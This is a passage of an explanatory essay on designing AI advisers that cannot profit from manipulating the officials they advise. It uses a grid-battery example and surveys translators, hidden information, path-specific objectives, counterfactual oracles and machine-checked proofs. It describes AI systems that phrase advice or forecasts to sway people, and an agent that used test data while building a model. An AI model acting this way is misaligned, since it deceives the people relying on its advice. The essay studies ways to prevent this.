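Drexler argues that good advice need not be optimised to win acceptance. The difference lies in what earns the adviser its score. Suppose battery D would be worth 10 to the ministry and B would be worth 8, but officials would accept D 50% of the time and B 90% of the time:

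- An adviser scored on what eventually happens expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 from recommending D and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from recommending B. It can raise either score by making its page more persuasive.
- An adviser scored on what *would* happen if the ministry built each battery gets 10 for D and 8 for B. The officials' reactions make no difference to its score.

Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. A supplier whose translator wins more contracts will sell more translators.

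Unlike Kumar and Garrabrant, Drexler thinks a safe AI can know about people. In his view, a system can know a great deal about the world and still keep to a narrow task, and models of what people approve of can make AI safer. His approach restricts each service's task more than its knowledge. That would suit a translator, which has to know how people understand things.

A current research system, described in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), divides the work in a similar way. Its AI agents carry out a study in rounds, and between rounds a scientist chooses, edits or replaces the next hypothesis. Separate "audit agents" can read the full record of the work, explain why the system ran an analysis, and reproduce its results. In one test, people with an audit agent reported problems that matched deliberately inserted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the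 paper and the code. An audit agent also revealed that the system had used test data while building a model, so the researchers reran the work from an earlier checkpoint.

These results suggest that a separate explainer can make people better at finding faults. They don't show what happens when the explainer slants its account. The system's agents are language models, which learned about people from human text. The scientist is also an expert in the subject, unlike most ministers.

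In the battery project, the science-only AI would send its 40 assumptions and all its figures to the translator. The translator would have a model of the minister's beliefs, so it could identify the belief about the electrolyte that needs correcting. Most of the persuasion risk would then lie with the translator, which may be more fluent than any official.

Moving the risk to the translator still helps, because the translator can make a bad battery sound good but can't search thousands of designs for one whose faults the minister will overlook. Anyone can compare the translator's figures with the original report. A second translator can also check the first, as a second chemist could, though two language models trained on similar text might flatter the minister in the same way.

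This protection disappears if the builders train both systems on the minister's approvals. Suppose the translator describes a battery more favorably when the report about it has a long appendix, and the minister then approves it more often. Training would lead the science-only AI to write longer appendices. It would be learning about the minister through the translator. To prevent this, the builders have to train the science-only AI on laboratory results and keep the minister's decisions out of its training.

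### Limited and hidden information about people

As a middle course, Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie might have a rough model of its programmers, good enough for interpreting their orders but too crude for manipulating them.

For the battery, the programmers might write a short file saying that the ministry wants to store four hours of power, does not want to hurt anyone and would want to know before anybody lost a home. An AI with that file could notice the village above the ore and ask about it, even though the data sheet has no column for villages. This would partly solve Yudkowsky's problem of the music collection in the burning house.

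Keeping the model rough is difficult because the AI would need a reliable way to detect when its reasoning had turned to people, including when it was modelling something that people only partly affect. For example, an AI can't size a grid battery without knowing when electricity demand peaks, but the daily demand curve reveals when people get up, cook and go to bed, and a midweek dip may reveal a holiday. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI studied it, but if the AI proposed one a second, they would have 86,400 to approve each day.

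An early critic of the genie doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness. The critic also thought that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it began to think about people, something must already be badly wrong with it. The second point is a good reason not to rely only on an AI's ignorance of people, but it is a weaker objection to using that ignorance as an extra safeguard when the AI's builders already have other reasons to trust it.

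In 2021, Christiano considered the related idea of hiding information about people from an AI. The aim was to make it easier for the AI to learn to answer honestly than to simulate people and guess what they believe. If the AI knew nothing about people, it would have no human model to reuse when answering. But Christiano expected information to leak. Anything people make, from a tool to a filing system, contains some information about how they think.

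Hiding everything else wouldn't be enough either, because the training answers show how people see the world. An AI that learns to match those answers can work out how to turn its own description of a battery into the one a person would give.

It is also hard to check that the hiding has worked. Builders could train a second AI, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the first one's internal workings, and then train the first so that the adversary fails. But an adversary that has already learned about people could answer correctly without extracting anything from the first AI. An adversary with too little time or computing power to learn those facts might miss information that the first AI still contains in disguised form.

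Christiano compared the approach to security through obscurity, in which a system is safe only while certain facts stay secret. Its safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an AI that was getting steadily better at working things out. Christiano preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood people well, and would return to this one only if those failed.

### Objectives that give no credit for influence

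Another option is to let the AI understand people but remove its reason to influence them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say how it ought to be and easy to manipulate for the worse. A person's preferences are an example. Their method rewards an AI for the results of its actions, except for results that come about by changing something delicate. For a page that an AI shows an official, the rule would be:

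score of a page = expected reward if the AI shows it but the official's preferences develop as they would have by default

Suppose the AI earns one point for each battery that officials approve. Officials approve 60% of the time after reading a page that gives the number of fires, 45% after a page that gives the percentage of sites without a fire, and 50% after the ministry's standard page. The rates differ only because the pages change how much officials mind a fire. Ordinary training scores the first two pages at 0.60 and 0.45, so the AI learns to give the number of fires. The new rule calculates both scores from the preferences officials would have had after reading the standard page. Both pages therefore score 0.50, and the AI has no reason to choose the more persuasive one.

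Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method in a very simple simulation. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person stays where they are. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path, but it has no incentive to push them in.

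Their second simulation shows the method's main weakness, which is that a program can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. The program recommends articles to ten types of user, who grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The new objective slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But tastes still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the program recommended articles at random.

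The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say nobody knows how to prove a system has it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many directions. A minister who has never thought about grid storage is less likely to have stable views about it. If the page that counts fires happens to be slightly quicker to produce, the AI will always show that one. Then 60% of officials will approve the battery, even though the AI gains nothing from the extra approvals.

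The ministry would also have to decide which of an official's beliefs are delicate. If the belief about how long the electrolyte lasts is delicate, the AI gets no credit for correcting it and so has no reason to explain anything. Otherwise, the AI gains by correcting only the mistakes that make its battery look worse. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice a complicated ethical decision. They also note that beliefs are hard to observe and that estimating what would have happened by default generally requires a simulation or strong assumptions.

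One of their shortcuts is to freeze the delicate part at its starting value. The ministry could record that a fire counts as much as $5 million, and the AI's score would use that figure even if the minister's views changed. The AI would then gain nothing by gradually getting the minister to lower the figure over 20 years of briefings. But if the minister had a good reason to change it, somebody would have to update the record by hand.

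An AI that makes forecasts can have a similar incentive. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle rewarded for being right may phrase its answer to make it come true. For example, a forecast that battery B will be cheap by 2030 could bring in the orders that make B cheap.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual oracle", which learns to answer as if nobody would read its answers. At random times, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people do see an answer, the oracle gets no reward, so it can't gain by influencing them. In a small experiment, a network learned to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, whose profits changed when investors saw the forecasts. Its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but stayed above zero for published ones, because it was predicting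 what profits would be if nobody had read the forecasts.

This works only for quantities that someone can measure later, such as prices and fire rates. No later measurement would show whether the oracle was right about which battery the ministry ought to prefer.

### Facts that need no persuasion

An AI can sometimes establish a fact without anyone having to find it convincing. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No person could read it all, but the Lean community certified it as correct within about a day.

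Kumar and Garrabrant's independent audit still works when the AI has a detailed model of people, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows why. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and several separately written programs checked the proof itself. Claude learned from a vast amount of human writing and can be very persuasive, but that gave it no advantage here because a proof checker can't be persuaded.

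The proof also shows that people can accept a result before anyone has explained it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports an independent check that found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations the main theorems depend on. Rubinstein is also preparing an account that mathematicians can read. Its second draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove outright.

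People still had to make sure the computer was checking the right statement, because a correct proof of the wrong one would have been useless. In the same way, a battery with a perfect score for "no fires" is useless if it fills a school with gas. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis the year before, and experts in Lean and number theory vetted the version in Mathlib.

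Some of the battery work allows the same kind of check. When the filter cuts 10,000 designs to 49, the AI can pair each of the 9,951 discarded designs with one that dominates it. With three attributes, a simple program could confirm the whole list with about 30,000 comparisons, so the ministry wouldn't have to trust the AI or read its reasons. But the program would use whatever fire rates the AI supplied, so a laboratory would have to check those, and it couldn't detect that an attribute had been left out of the comparison.

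No such check can settle a trade-off. B costs $20 million more than A and has 5 fewer fires per 10,000 site-years, so on cost and fires alone, B is better if preventing one fire is worth more than $4 million. A computer can verify that statement, but the ministry has to decide whether preventing a fire is worth that much, and the AI has to use words to ask someone there.

### Who would hold the knowledge

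The table shows where each design puts the four kinds of knowledge when the AI asks about the batteries.

| Design | Conventions | Concerns | Understanding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared data sheet | The committee, which gives the AI the format | The committee | The committee, from tests on users | The committee, in part, from the same tests |
| Short list of answers | The people who write the list | The people who write the list | The people who write the list | Nobody needs it, but the AI could exploit it if the listed answers can sway people |
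| Separate translator | The translator | The ministry, which tells the AI and the translator | The translator | The translator |
| Limited or hidden information | The AI | The AI, in rough form | Kept from the AI, which may infer some of it | Kept from the AI, which may infer some of it |
| Objective that ignores influence | The AI | The AI | The AI | The AI, which gets no credit for using it |
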